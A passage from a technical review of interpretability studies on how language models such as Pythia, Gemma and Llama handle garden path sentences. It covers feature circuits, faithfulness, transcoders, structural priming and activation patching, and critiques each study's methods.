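ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that this feature adds to the vector. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the size of the activations. The penalty makes most activations exactly zero on any given word, so only a few active features make up each vector.

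It is reasonable to call a feature an object detector if it is active on object nouns and almost nowhere else. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers rated features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

Hanna and Mueller took their method from that study. It treats each feature as a component of the model, estimates its effect on the output by attribution patching with integrated gradients, and keeps the features whose effect exceeds a threshold. These features and the strongest connections between them form a feature circuit. For Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller also reused the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained, one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features and takes vectors of 512 numbers. For Gemma-2-2b, they used public autoencoders with 16,384 features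 each.

### The sentences and the two next words

The sentences came from a set of 72, 24 of each type, that Arehalli and colleagues had used. Hanna and Mueller cut each sentence off before the disambiguating word and wrote two unambiguous versions of it by changing the verb.

| Type | Ambiguous opening | Verb that forces the first reading | Verb that forces the other reading | Next words compared |
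|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | rejected | arrived | comma / "was" |
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | wrote | said | full stop / "was" |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | moved | shown | full stop / "was" |

They gave every sentence of a type the same number of tokens, so that they could average a feature's effect at the verb or the final noun over all 24. Their measure was the probability of the punctuation mark (GP, for garden path) minus that of "was" (non-GP):

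$$m = p(\text{GP}) - p(\text{non-GP})$$

Both models favoured the comma in ambiguous NP/Z sentences but "was" in ambiguous NP/S sentences. By this measure, only NP/Z leads them to the wrong reading. NP/S sentences could still have a garden path effect in the usual sense, because "was" may be even more likely after "The guitarist knew that the song".

The measure failed for MV/RR. After openings such as "The woman shown the mail", Pythia-70m gave little probability to either a full stop or "was". Its most likely next word was "to", which doesn't show which reading the model favors. Hanna and Mueller therefore left this type out of the main analysis, so they present no circuit for the ambiguity that slows people down most.

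They considered using larger sets of words for each reading, but in early trials this made no difference because the chosen words were already the most probable ones. Deciding which verbs to include is also hard, since each has to be one that can't be a participle.

The choice of baseline has a larger effect on what the circuits can explain. A feature's score estimates how much $m$ would change if the feature's activation fell to zero, so it has the same drawback as zero ablation of a head. A detector for the word "the" could get a high score even if it is equally active with and without a comma after "hunted", in which case it can't explain the garden path effect. Scoring each feature by the change in its activation between the two sentences would give this detector a zero. Hanna and Mueller note that the baseline could come from a second sentence, but they always use zero in their experiments.

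### Word detectors in early layers, grammar in later ones

The circuit for NP/Z in Pythia-70m has 65 features and the one for NP/S has 155, using a threshold of 0.1 for features and 0.001 for connections. Hanna and Mueller labelled all the features by hand, using a website that shows the texts on which each feature is most active. They also tried having language models write the labels, but those labels tended to describe words and topics and miss grammatical patterns.

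Most of the features are word detectors in the embeddings and the first two layers. Feature 0/8234 (layer 0, number 8,234) is active only on "the". Others respond to nouns or to past tense verbs. Features that reflect the structure of the sentence appear in the upper layers of the six-layer model:

| Feature | Active on | Relation to the two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3/835 | Subjects of clauses that complete a verb, as in "determine if *a complaint* has merit" | At "song" in "The guitarist knew the song", it fits the subject reading |
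| 4/8505 | Object nouns and nouns after prepositions | At "bill" or "song", it fits the object reading |
| 4/14907 | Words that could end a subordinate clause | At "bill", it fits the object reading; at "signed", the subject reading |

Feature 4/8505 covers the two places where English uses forms such as "him" rather than "he". Hanna and Mueller take this as a hint that the model has learned a general category like the accusative case. In their simplified diagram, the circuit for NP/Z also has separate groups of features for "the" before an object and "the" before a subject. The model may therefore have begun to favour a reading at "the", one word before the noun.

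The effects of the labelled grammatical features mostly match their meanings. Object detectors favour the comma, and subject detectors favour "was". The effects of the word detectors are harder to explain, because the presence of "the" is not evidence for either reading. Hanna and Mueller describe these detectors as heuristics unrelated to syntax, but the effects could also result from the zero baseline. Setting a detector for "the" or "signed" to zero removes information about a word that later layers need for any analysis, which would change even a perfect parser's output.

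Some features seemed to be active at random or on nearly all text. Their effects had no consistent direction, and Hanna and Mueller left them out of the interpretation. The Gemma-2-2b circuits have 182 features for NP/Z and 179 for NP/S. Their layout is similar, with word features in the lower layers and grammatical features in the upper ones.

### Switching the features on and off

High scores and plausible labels don't prove that the model uses a feature as its label suggests. Hanna and Mueller therefore set groups of labelled features to fixed values to try to shift the model's predictions for each type of sentence towards the reading those predictions had not favoured.

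| Features in Pythia-70m | NP/Z, towards the subject reading | NP/S, towards the object reading |
|---|---|---|
| Subject detectors, at the final noun | 2.0 | 0 |
| Object detectors, at the final noun | 0 | 2.0 |
| Clause-end detectors | 2.0 at the verb, 0 at the final noun | not changed |
| Detectors of verbs that take a clause | not changed | 0 |

The change reversed the model's preference, so it favoured "was" in NP/Z sentences and a full stop in NP/S sentences. Changing equal numbers of randomly chosen features had no visible effect.

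They then repeated the experiment on Huang and colleagues' full benchmark, with 7,952 NP/Z sentences and 7,948 NP/S sentences. The same features reversed the preference again, and random features again had no effect. The 24 original sentences of each type are a tiny part of the benchmark, so this is good evidence that the features don't depend on a few particular words.

These interventions act at the verb and the final noun, where any cause of the spike must be. They show that the features can control the choice between the two next words, but they give little evidence of how much each feature normally contributes. The value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activation of the labelled features in layers 3 to 5. The experiment also changed several groups at once, so it can't separate the effect of removing the object features from that of boosting the subject features. Setting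 only the object detectors to zero would better test whether the spike depends on them.

The random control is also weak. Most features are at zero on any given word, so switching off a random one usually changes nothing. A stricter control would pick random features only from those active at that word.

A reversed preference can also leave most of the spike in place. In the invented deer example, a comma has a probability of 0.285 after "deer" and "ran" has a probability of 0.0021. Suppose an intervention lowers the comma's probability to 0.001 and the other words gain in proportion. "Ran" rises only to 0.0029. It is now more likely than a comma, but its surprisal has fallen by just 0.48 bits, out of a garden path effect of 4.23. Hanna and Mueller plot only the difference between the two probabilities, so their plots can't distinguish this case from a substantial change in the verb's probability.

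The results in Gemma-2-2b were similar. Hanna and Mueller set features to 100 instead of 2.0, because activations in this model's autoencoders are generally much larger. The NP/Z preference reversed as before. In NP/S sentences, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while the probability of "was" fell to one in a billion, a surprisal of about 30 bits. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but well over 99% of the probability was on other words, and they acknowledge that some of these had probably become more likely than either.

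### Evidence for two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller recorded the activations of the labelled features in layers 3 to 5 on the ambiguous sentences to find out whether the model represents one reading or both. Features for the garden path reading and features for the correct reading both had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. More than half of the features in each group were active, for both NP/Z and NP/S sentences. They conclude that the model represents both readings explicitly.

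Part of this result follows from how the features were selected. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by a gradient, so a feature that is never active scores zero and can't enter the circuit. At least some sentences must activate both the object-reading and subject-reading features, because both average percentages are above 50%, and they couldn't add up to more than 100% if every sentence activated only one group. The model might still settle on a single reading in other sentences, which the averages would hide.

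They also trained a parse probe based on Eisape and colleagues' design and applied it to the states at the verb and the final noun. For NP/Z sentences, the probe gave the highest probability to the parse in which the noun is the verb's object. For NP/S sentences, it favoured the parse with no link between the noun and the verb. Both parses kept a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where the probe performed poorly.

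This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe also gave some probability to the impossible option in most of the unambiguous sentences. It performed worst on NP/Z sentences like "After the politician arrived the bill". A probability above zero may therefore mean only that the probe is uncertain.

The probe and the circuit seem to rely on some of the same information. Hanna and Mueller ranked features by their influence on the probe and compared the top ones with the circuit's features in the same layer. The probe's top features included 60% to 80% of the circuit's features in the embeddings, and 35% to 45% in layers 3 and 4. They expected almost no overlap by chance, but they assumed a random choice from all 32,768 features, most of which are inactive on these sentences and couldn't score highly by either method. This matters most in the embeddings, where the few words in the sentences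 determine which features can be active.

Even if the model represents both readings, it may not detect that they are incompatible. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it, and they leave open whether either model has a mechanism that decides between the readings. Next-word prediction doesn't require such a mechanism, because object features can raise the probability of a comma while subject features raise that of "was", and the softmax combines the two.

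### Questions about the finished sentence

These results all concern what the models predict before they read the disambiguating word. To study recovery, Hanna and Mueller gave the models complete sentences followed by yes-or-no questions. For "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the questions included "Did the boy smile?" (yes) and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no). Each sentence had one question with each answer, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

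Pythia-70m scored exactly 50% and also failed on two easier sets of questions. Gemma-2-2b answered 83.3% correctly for NP/S sentences and 70.9% for NP/Z, so the rest of the analysis used only Gemma-2-2b.

Hanna and Mueller define repair and reanalysis by which features the model uses from the disambiguating word onwards. A model repairs if its output relies on the subject and object features it computed earlier. It reanalyses if its output relies only on neutral earlier features, such as word detectors, from which it may compute new subject and object features.

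They built a new circuit for the questions, using $p(\text{Yes}) - p(\text{No})$ as the measure, and compared it with the circuit for next-word prediction. The two circuits had no features in common for NP/S and shared 0.2% of their combined features for NP/Z. The most influential features for the questions had little to do with syntax. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of those were active on phrases of agreement such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

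Ablating features from the next-word circuits also had little effect on the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ablating the ten features that most favoured one reading.

| Features removed | NP/S questions | NP/Z questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 70.9 |
| NP/S features for the garden path reading | 83.3 | 70.9 |
| NP/S features for the correct reading | 83.3 | 75.0 |
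| NP/Z features for the garden path reading | 85.4 | 72.9 |
| NP/Z features for the correct reading | 83.3 | 70.9 |
| MV/RR features for the garden path reading | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| MV/RR features for the correct reading | 83.3 | 60.4 |

The only large changes came from features found on a different type of sentence. Each column is based on 48 questions, so one question is worth about 2 percentage points. The rise to 79.2% is four more correct answers, and the fall to 60.4% is five fewer. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the MV/RR features carried some general information about the reading, but they involve too few answers to support that conclusion.

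Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma-2-2b doesn't repair its first analysis. It also doesn't seem to reanalyse the sentence the way people are thought to, because the new features it uses to answer the questions aren't syntactic. They don't rule out that their method missed a reanalysis mechanism.

It could have missed one if the scores are averages over questions with the answer "Yes" and questions with the answer "No". A feature that encodes the correct reading should push the model towards "Yes" for "Did the boy smile?" and towards "No" for "Did the boy feed the chicken?", so its effects would cancel in the average, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would keep its full score. The circuit would then consist mostly of features like the one for "Certainly", whatever else the model was using. Measuring the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one would avoid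 this. The small effect of the ablations is therefore better evidence against repair than the lack of overlap.

### How much of the behaviour the circuits reproduce

To test how complete the circuits are, Hanna and Mueller calculate faithfulness for each sentence and then take the average:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{m(C, x) - m(\varnothing, x)}{m(M, x) - m(\varnothing, x)}\right]$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every feature set to zero. Here $m$ is the difference between the two words' logits, although they had selected the features by the difference in probabilities.

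| Model | Type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

None of these values is close to the ideal of 1, even though the test keeps some early features whether or not they are in the circuit (the embeddings and layer 0 in Pythia, layers 0 to 2 in Gemma). Many word detectors matter for only one of the 24 sentences, so they don't reach the threshold on average, but the model still needs them. Low values aren't unusual for circuits small enough to label by hand. In Marks and colleagues' study of subject-verb agreement, a circuit with 86 nodes had a faithfulness of 0.21.

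The NP/Z figure of 3.48 is more serious, because the models prefer the wrong reading for this type. It means the circuit shifts the logit difference about three and a half times as far as the full model does. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit is missing many features that favour the garden path reading and would normally counteract the others. Those missing features matter most for explaining the spike, because they make "was" surprising.

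Some of the excess may come from averaging the ratios, since a few sentences with a tiny total effect can inflate the average, as in the indirect object circuit. Suppose the full model shifts the logit difference by 2 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and the circuit shifts it by 1 in both. The ratios are 0.5 and 10, so the faithfulness is their average, 5.25. Marks and colleagues average the shifts before dividing, which gives 0.95. Reporting the NP/Z result both ways would show how much of the 3.48 comes from sentences where the full model's shift is close to zero.

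As Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold to include more features, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand. They tested the circuits on the same sentences they had used to find them, and did not check what the connections between features do, such as whether they work like AND or OR gates.

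### What the autoencoder leaves out

The features don't capture everything in an activation vector. Marks and colleagues write the vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In their Pythia-70m autoencoders, the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance. That can still include information the model depends on. When they removed the error terms of the residual stream from their agreement circuits, the model's performance suffered severely. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which tests a different attribution method on the same kind of circuit, reports the same pattern.

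Marks and colleagues include the error terms $\epsilon(x)$ in their circuits as nodes without an interpretation, which shows how much of the effect runs through them. Hanna and Mueller describe their nodes only as features and don't report how much of the garden path behaviour depends on the error. If part of the object reading at "bill" is in $\epsilon(x)$, a search over features won't find that part, however low the threshold.

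### Transcoders and circuit-tracer

An autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features can be used in place of the block's computation. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the MLP outputs of later layers, which makes the resulting circuits sparser but the transcoder harder to train.

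*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free software library that builds circuits from transcoders. It holds the model's attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input. The input to each transcoder feature is then a linear function of earlier features, so the library can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another exactly. With sparse autoencoders, these effects had to be estimated. The library works from a single sentence, without a set of matched examples, and handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier free tools handled at most 2 billion.

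An experimenter could trace the deer sentence with and without the comma in Gemma-2-2b and compare the two graphs. The default settings would probably miss the spike, because the library analyzes only the ten most likely next words, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and "ran" is unlikely to be among them. But the experimenter can choose another target, such as the difference between the logits of "ran" and a comma.

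Fixing the attention weights is a bigger limitation here, because the comma can influence the state at "deer" only through attention. A graph with fixed attention can show what information a head moved from the comma or from "hunted", but not why the head attended there. Hanna and colleagues say that transcoder circuits often miss features that matter for attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for inspecting features, lists a newer tool that also traces attention.

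Labelling is still mostly manual, and transcoders have error terms too. Each graph also explains only one sentence, and Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of a task. For garden paths, that would mean combining the graphs of at least 24 sentences.

*Priors in Time* (2025) tests another kind of feature, from its Temporal Feature Analyzers, on 50 garden path sentences such as "The old man the boat" and 50 controls such as "The sailors man the boat". The results suggest that these features encode the structure of a sentence as it unfolds. But the test compares how similar the features of different words are, so it doesn't show what produces the surprisal spike.

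### Are learned features better than neurons?

Marks and colleagues argued for feature circuits partly by comparing them with neurons. In their agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit explained most of the model's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. They acknowledged that the comparison was uneven because the feature circuits included error terms, each of which is a whole vector.

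Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a more basic problem, which is that the "neurons" in that comparison were single dimensions of a component's output, after the last matrix of the MLP block had mixed the real neurons together. When they measured neurons before that matrix, at the output of the function $g$, the circuits were about 100 times smaller on the same kind of agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. The remaining gap closed when they replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed and needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, with no error terms.

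Transcoders may be recovering the model's individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for features whose input and output directions both match those of a single neuron. In later layers, these features accounted for close to half of all feature activations. They also reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different starting point, whereas the other features varied more. If a feature that detects objects disappeared in a second training run, it would be a poor candidate for the cause of the surprisal spike. Hanna and Mueller used one set of autoencoders per model, so they couldn't test whether their features would reappear.

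The same study gives some reasons to keep using learned features. Transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately and were much better at representing specific pairs of words. The best transcoder feature for a pair was most active on that pair in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons matched or outperformed transcoders on a set of broader categories. "Object of a verb" is a broad category, so neurons might represent it well, while a combination like "hunted the" might need a learned feature.

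Another criticism is that a feature can have a clear meaning without affecting the model's output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) trained autoencoders on models of artificial languages and found meaningful features, but changing them did not have the intended effects. The paper argues for including causal effects in the autoencoder's training. Hanna and Mueller's interventions on labelled features did change the prediction in the expected direction, which answers the criticism for the features they tested but not for the rest of the circuit.

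Circuits may also be less specific to a task than they appear. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage to a task as ablating its own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The neurons identified by two attribution methods also overlapped by only 16%. They report preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't solve these problems.

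Hanna and Mueller's larger experiment is evidence that the effect is consistent, since the same few groups of features worked across thousands of sentences. It doesn't test specificity, because the random features used as a control didn't belong to any circuit. A better control would set the features of a different grammatical circuit, such as the one for subject-verb agreement, to the same values at "bill". If that also reversed the preference for the comma, the subject and object detectors would be part of a general mechanism for predicting verbs, and researchers would still need to find what is particular to garden paths. Pythia-70m has only 12,288 neurons, so it would also take little compute to repeat the whole search with neurons, using the unambiguous sentence as the baseline instead of zero.

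## Where the abandoned reading is stored: patching in models of up to 70 billion parameters

The larger of the two models that Hanna and Mueller studied has fewer than 3 billion parameters. Ding patched models of up to 70 billion, swapping the whole state at chosen words instead of searching for features. The study measures how a garden path sentence affects later sentences, not the surprisal spike itself. In particular, it tests whether a model that has read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is more likely to treat a noun as an object in the next sentence.

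The results are still relevant to where the spike comes from, because the model computed the states at "the deer" before it read "ran". If the model gets the object reading from those states when it processes later text, that reading was already there when it gave "ran" a low probability, but this doesn't show that the stored reading caused the low probability.

### Priming with a garden path sentence

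People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just come across, an effect called structural priming. *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues, 2006) used this effect to test whether readers fully discard the wrong analysis. Participants read a garden path sentence and then completed aloud a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". In the first experiment, 33.6% of completions gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after a version of the garden path sentence with a comma. The object analysis still seemed to affect what people said next, even though it had turned out to be wrong.

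Ding adapted this experiment for 24 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and ran every priming test on 22 of them. The garden path sentence is the prime, and the fragment after it is the target. The main set has 93 NP/Z sentences, 69 from Amouyal and colleagues and 24 from Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Ding held back another 48 until the analysis was final, and 42 came from Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues' *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (2001). The prime and target never share a content word, so repeated words can't explain the priming.

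One measure, $L$, is the model's preference for an object in the target:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

Both probabilities are conditioned on the prime. The two strings differ only in where the comma goes, so $L$ gives the log odds of "the baby" being the object of "washed" rather than the start of a new clause. The other measure, $S$, is the surprisal of the disambiguating word in a second garden path sentence:

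$$S = -\log P(\text{cried} \mid \text{While the nurse washed the baby})$$

A high $S$ means that the model expected the baby to be the object. Both measures are in nats.

### The four-way contrast

After reading a sentence with a missing comma, a model may assign a higher probability to another missing comma, which would raise $L$ even without an object reading. The study therefore adds versions with an intransitive verb to the comparison between the garden path prime and its comma version, as in the crossed design with "hunted" and "waited" described earlier. The values of $L$ in this table are invented, but their averages match the study's.

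| Prime | Example | $L$ in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 1.50 |
| Intransitive verb | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.60 |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | −0.40 |
| Intransitive verb, comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | −0.58 |
| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | 1.73 |

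The contrast, for either measure $X$, is

$$A_X = (X_{\text{garden path}} - X_{\text{intransitive}}) - (X_{\text{comma}} - X_{\text{intransitive, comma}})$$

The difference between the two differences is $(1.50 - 0.60) - (-0.40 + 0.58) = 0.72$. This effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which are the conditions for the garden path. Replacing the garden path sentence with the sentence that has a real object gives 0.95, so the garden path has 76% of the effect of a real object.

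### The object reading persists

Ding calls the value of $A_L$ the residue of the abandoned analysis. It averaged 0.72 nats over 22 models, enough to roughly double the odds of an object in the next sentence. It was positive in all 22 models, and reliably so in all but Pythia-160M. The median was 0.36 nats on the held-out sentences and 1.05 on Christianson and colleagues' items. The residue did not grow consistently with model size. On the main set, it was 0.16 nats in GPT-2, 1.16 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.52 in Llama-3.1-70B.

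The effect also appears in text that the models write. When 12 models continued fragments like "While the nurse washed", the same contrast raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5.0 percentage points. NP/S primes had a much smaller lingering effect, 0.03 nats, but they were a poor test because the targets were still NP/Z fragments. Even a real object in an NP/S prime had an effect of only 0.03 to 0.20 nats on those targets.

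The four-way contrast doesn't rule out one version of the punctuation explanation, that a model might learn that this writer omits commas specifically after verbs that can take objects. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" tests this because it omits the same comma after the same verb, but "they" can't be an object. If punctuation habits were responsible, this sentence would prime objects as strongly as the garden path sentence does. Measured against this sentence and its intransitive counterpart, the residue was still 0.47 nats and positive in all 22 models. About two thirds of the residue therefore requires a noun phrase that could be an object. Ding attributes the rest to the model expecting an object after "hunted", before it reads any noun.

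Another control tests whether the words "hunted the deer" are enough to produce the residue, regardless of grammar. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the verb is passive, so the deer can't be its object. The median residue was only 12% of the usual one, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and above 50% in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some of the strongest models therefore seem to compute an object reading from neighbouring words even when the grammar rules it out. This complicates the patching results for Llama-3.1-70B, because its states at "the deer" may reflect the nearest verb as well as a parse of the sentence.

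### Adaptation to the correct reading

On the other measure, surprisal at a later garden path, the residue averaged only 0.05 nats. It was reliably positive in five models and reliably negative in four. A negative value means that the garden path sentence made the model assign less probability to an object. This suggests that a separate effect, which Ding calls the adaptation, works against the residue. In this effect, a sentence where the deer turns out to be a subject makes the model assign more probability to the same thing happening again.

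The two effects depend on different properties of the prime. One property is how strongly the model expects an object after "hunted", measured as $\log P(\text{the}) - \log P(\text{comma})$. The other is the garden path effect, which is the error at the disambiguating word. Stronger object expectation raised the residue on both measures in all 22 models. A larger garden path effect lowered the residue on $S$ in 21 of the 22 models but raised it on $L$ in most models.

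The median correlation between the strength of the wrong analysis and the size of the spike was only 0.22. The verbs after which a model most strongly predicts an object are not reliably the ones with the largest spikes, at least when that prediction is measured before the noun appears.

Sentences with larger spikes may differ in other ways, so a further experiment kept each opening fixed up to "the deer" and changed only what followed. This varied the surprisal of the disambiguating word without changing the object analysis. More surprising words lowered the residue on $S$ in the three models that had shown the relation across sentences (t values from −4.1 to −6.4), but had almost no effect in two models that hadn't. The total surprisal of the continuation predicted little, which links the adaptation to the error at the disambiguating word.

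Psycholinguists have two accounts of priming that match these effects. In one, a structure stays active after use. In the other, readers adjust their expectations in proportion to how wrong they were. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a similar division with unambiguous sentences such as "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". They averaged Llama-2-13B's states after several sentences with one structure and added the result to its state in a new sentence. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, this moved the model towards that structure. When a model reads the sentences themselves, unexpected structures produce stronger priming, as the second account predicts, but adding the averaged states didn't reproduce this effect.

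### Patching "the deer" and "ran into the woods"

Later text could pick up the object reading from the states at "the deer", or from those at "ran into the woods", which are more recent and can encode the corrected analysis. To find out which, Ding patched nine models in four steps:

1. Run the garden path prime and save its states.
2. Run it again, but after every layer overwrite the states at "the deer" with those from the comma version, where the deer is already a subject. Recompute all the states that follow.
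3. Score the target while it attends to a mixture of the two runs, with states from the second run at the chosen words and original states everywhere else.
4. Do the same with the intransitive sentences and subtract the result, as in the four-way contrast.

The chosen words are "the deer", the main clause "ran into the woods", or both. The surviving share of the residue is $A_L^{\text{patched}} / A_L$. The last two columns show how much each replacement changes the contrast for $S$.

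| Model | Residue on $L$ (nats) | Share left, "the deer" replaced | Share left, main clause replaced | Change on $S$, "the deer" (nats) | Change on $S$, main clause (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.26 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.89 | −0.55 | 0.93 |
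| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.34 | −0.84 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.09 | 0.28 | 1.03 | −0.83 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.96 | −1.11 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 | 0.01 | 1.94 | −0.72 | 1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.89 | −0.79 | 1.46 |

Replacing "the deer" left 0.37 of the residue on average, and replacing the main clause left 1.01. (These averages give more weight to models with more precise estimates.) In every model, replacing the noun phrase left less of the residue than replacing the main clause. In the two largest, it left only 0.01, although the 95% intervals extend to 0.21 and 0.22.

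Replacing the main clause in those two models nearly doubled the residue. This makes sense if the main clause holds the adaptation, which normally works against the residue. The results for $S$ support that explanation. In all nine models, replacing "the deer" made the next garden path less surprising, and replacing the main clause made it more surprising. In Llama-3.1-70B, the object reading at "the deer" adds 0.79 nats, or 1.1 bits, to the surprisal of a word like "cried" in the next sentence. This is the closest the study comes to patching a spike, but the patched states and the spike are in different sentences.

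Two checks make it unlikely that the patch reduces the residue merely by damaging the model or adding information about the comma. In the first, the replacement states also came from an object reading, in a copy of the prime preceded by "It was a quiet morning", and 70% to 111% of the residue remained in the seven models tested. In the second, they came from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, and only 4% to 47% remained.

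Replacing only the noun phrase left almost none of the residue in the largest models, but when Ding replaced the noun phrase and the main clause together, 0.32 to 0.67 of it remained. Ding attributes this to the second patch removing the adaptation as well. If so, part of the preference for an object comes from somewhere other than "the deer", and in the two largest models the adaptation happens to cancel that part when only the noun phrase is replaced. The most likely source is the verb. Neither patch replaces its state, no comma follows it, and the control with "they" had already suggested that about a third of the residue comes from the object expected after "hunted".

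### Lower and middle layers

In three of the models, the study also replaced the states at "the deer" only from a certain layer upwards. An attention head at a later word computes a key vector and a value vector from each earlier state. The key helps determine how much attention that position gets, and the value is the information the head takes from it. A partial replacement leaves the original keys and values in all the layers below that one.

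| Share of the residue left when the replacement starts at | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first layer | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| a quarter of the way up | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| halfway up | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| three quarters of the way up | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Replacing the upper half had no effect in Llama and Mistral, and replacing the upper quarter had none in Qwen. Ding concludes that the model reads the object analysis from the lower and middle layers when it processes later text. The largest step is in the second quarter of the network in Llama and Mistral but in the third quarter in Qwen, so the depth varies between models of about the same size. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found a compatible pattern in simple sentences such as "The actor will see the chef". Patching worked at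 the subject noun in early layers but had to be at the final token in late layers.

The upper layers might still contain the object reading. If the model can use the copy in either half of the network when it processes later text, replacing the upper half alone will have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this OR-gate problem for single components. Ruling it out would require the opposite patch, which puts new states in the lower half and restores the original ones in the upper half.

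These results also separate the residue from the spike. The replacement from halfway up includes the last layer's output at "deer", which the model uses to predict the next word. Once that output comes from the comma version, "ran" has the same surprisal as in that version, so the garden path effect in the prime is gone. Yet in Llama and Mistral, the whole residue survives in later sentences, so it can't come from the final steps that produce the spike.

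The object reading in the lower and middle layers could still be an earlier step towards the spike, because the upper layers at "deer" can also use it. Testing this would require changing only the lower and middle layers, letting the rest of the network recompute, and measuring the surprisal of "ran". The study reports only the effects on the target.

### The role probe and the role direction

Ding trained a linear probe on the states at "the deer" to distinguish object nouns ("While the man hunted the deer it ran") from subject nouns ("While the man slept the deer ran"). None of the training sentences had a comma before the noun, but the probe classified nouns that followed a comma with 96% to 99% accuracy in all seven models tested. It can't have learned only which verbs take objects, because "hunted" comes before an object in the training sentences but before a subject in "While the man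 hunted, the deer".

Ding then changed the states to see whether the residue shrank. At each layer, the difference between the average object state and the average subject state gives a role direction. In the middle half of the layers, Ding moved the states at "the deer" along this direction until they matched the subject average. For comparison, Ding made the same shift along three random directions.

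Patching the role direction left 0.50 to 0.92 of the residue, and patching the random directions left 0.42 to 0.83. The role direction removed more than the random ones in only three of the seven models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B. In six of the seven, patching the role direction removed less than replacing the whole state did.

The random directions had a large effect, considering that they should carry no information about roles. Other work suggests that this is common when the push is strong. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested random directions of the same size as its steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's states to change its behaviour. The random directions had measurable effects in both Qwen and Llama, but with opposite signs. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) report a gap between probing and steering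 much like Ding's in *A Bag of Concepts?*, which studied three models with 12 or 27 billion parameters. Who did something to whom could be read from the model's state almost perfectly with a probe, but pushing the state along a fitted role direction changed the model's assignment of roles no more than equally strong control pushes did.

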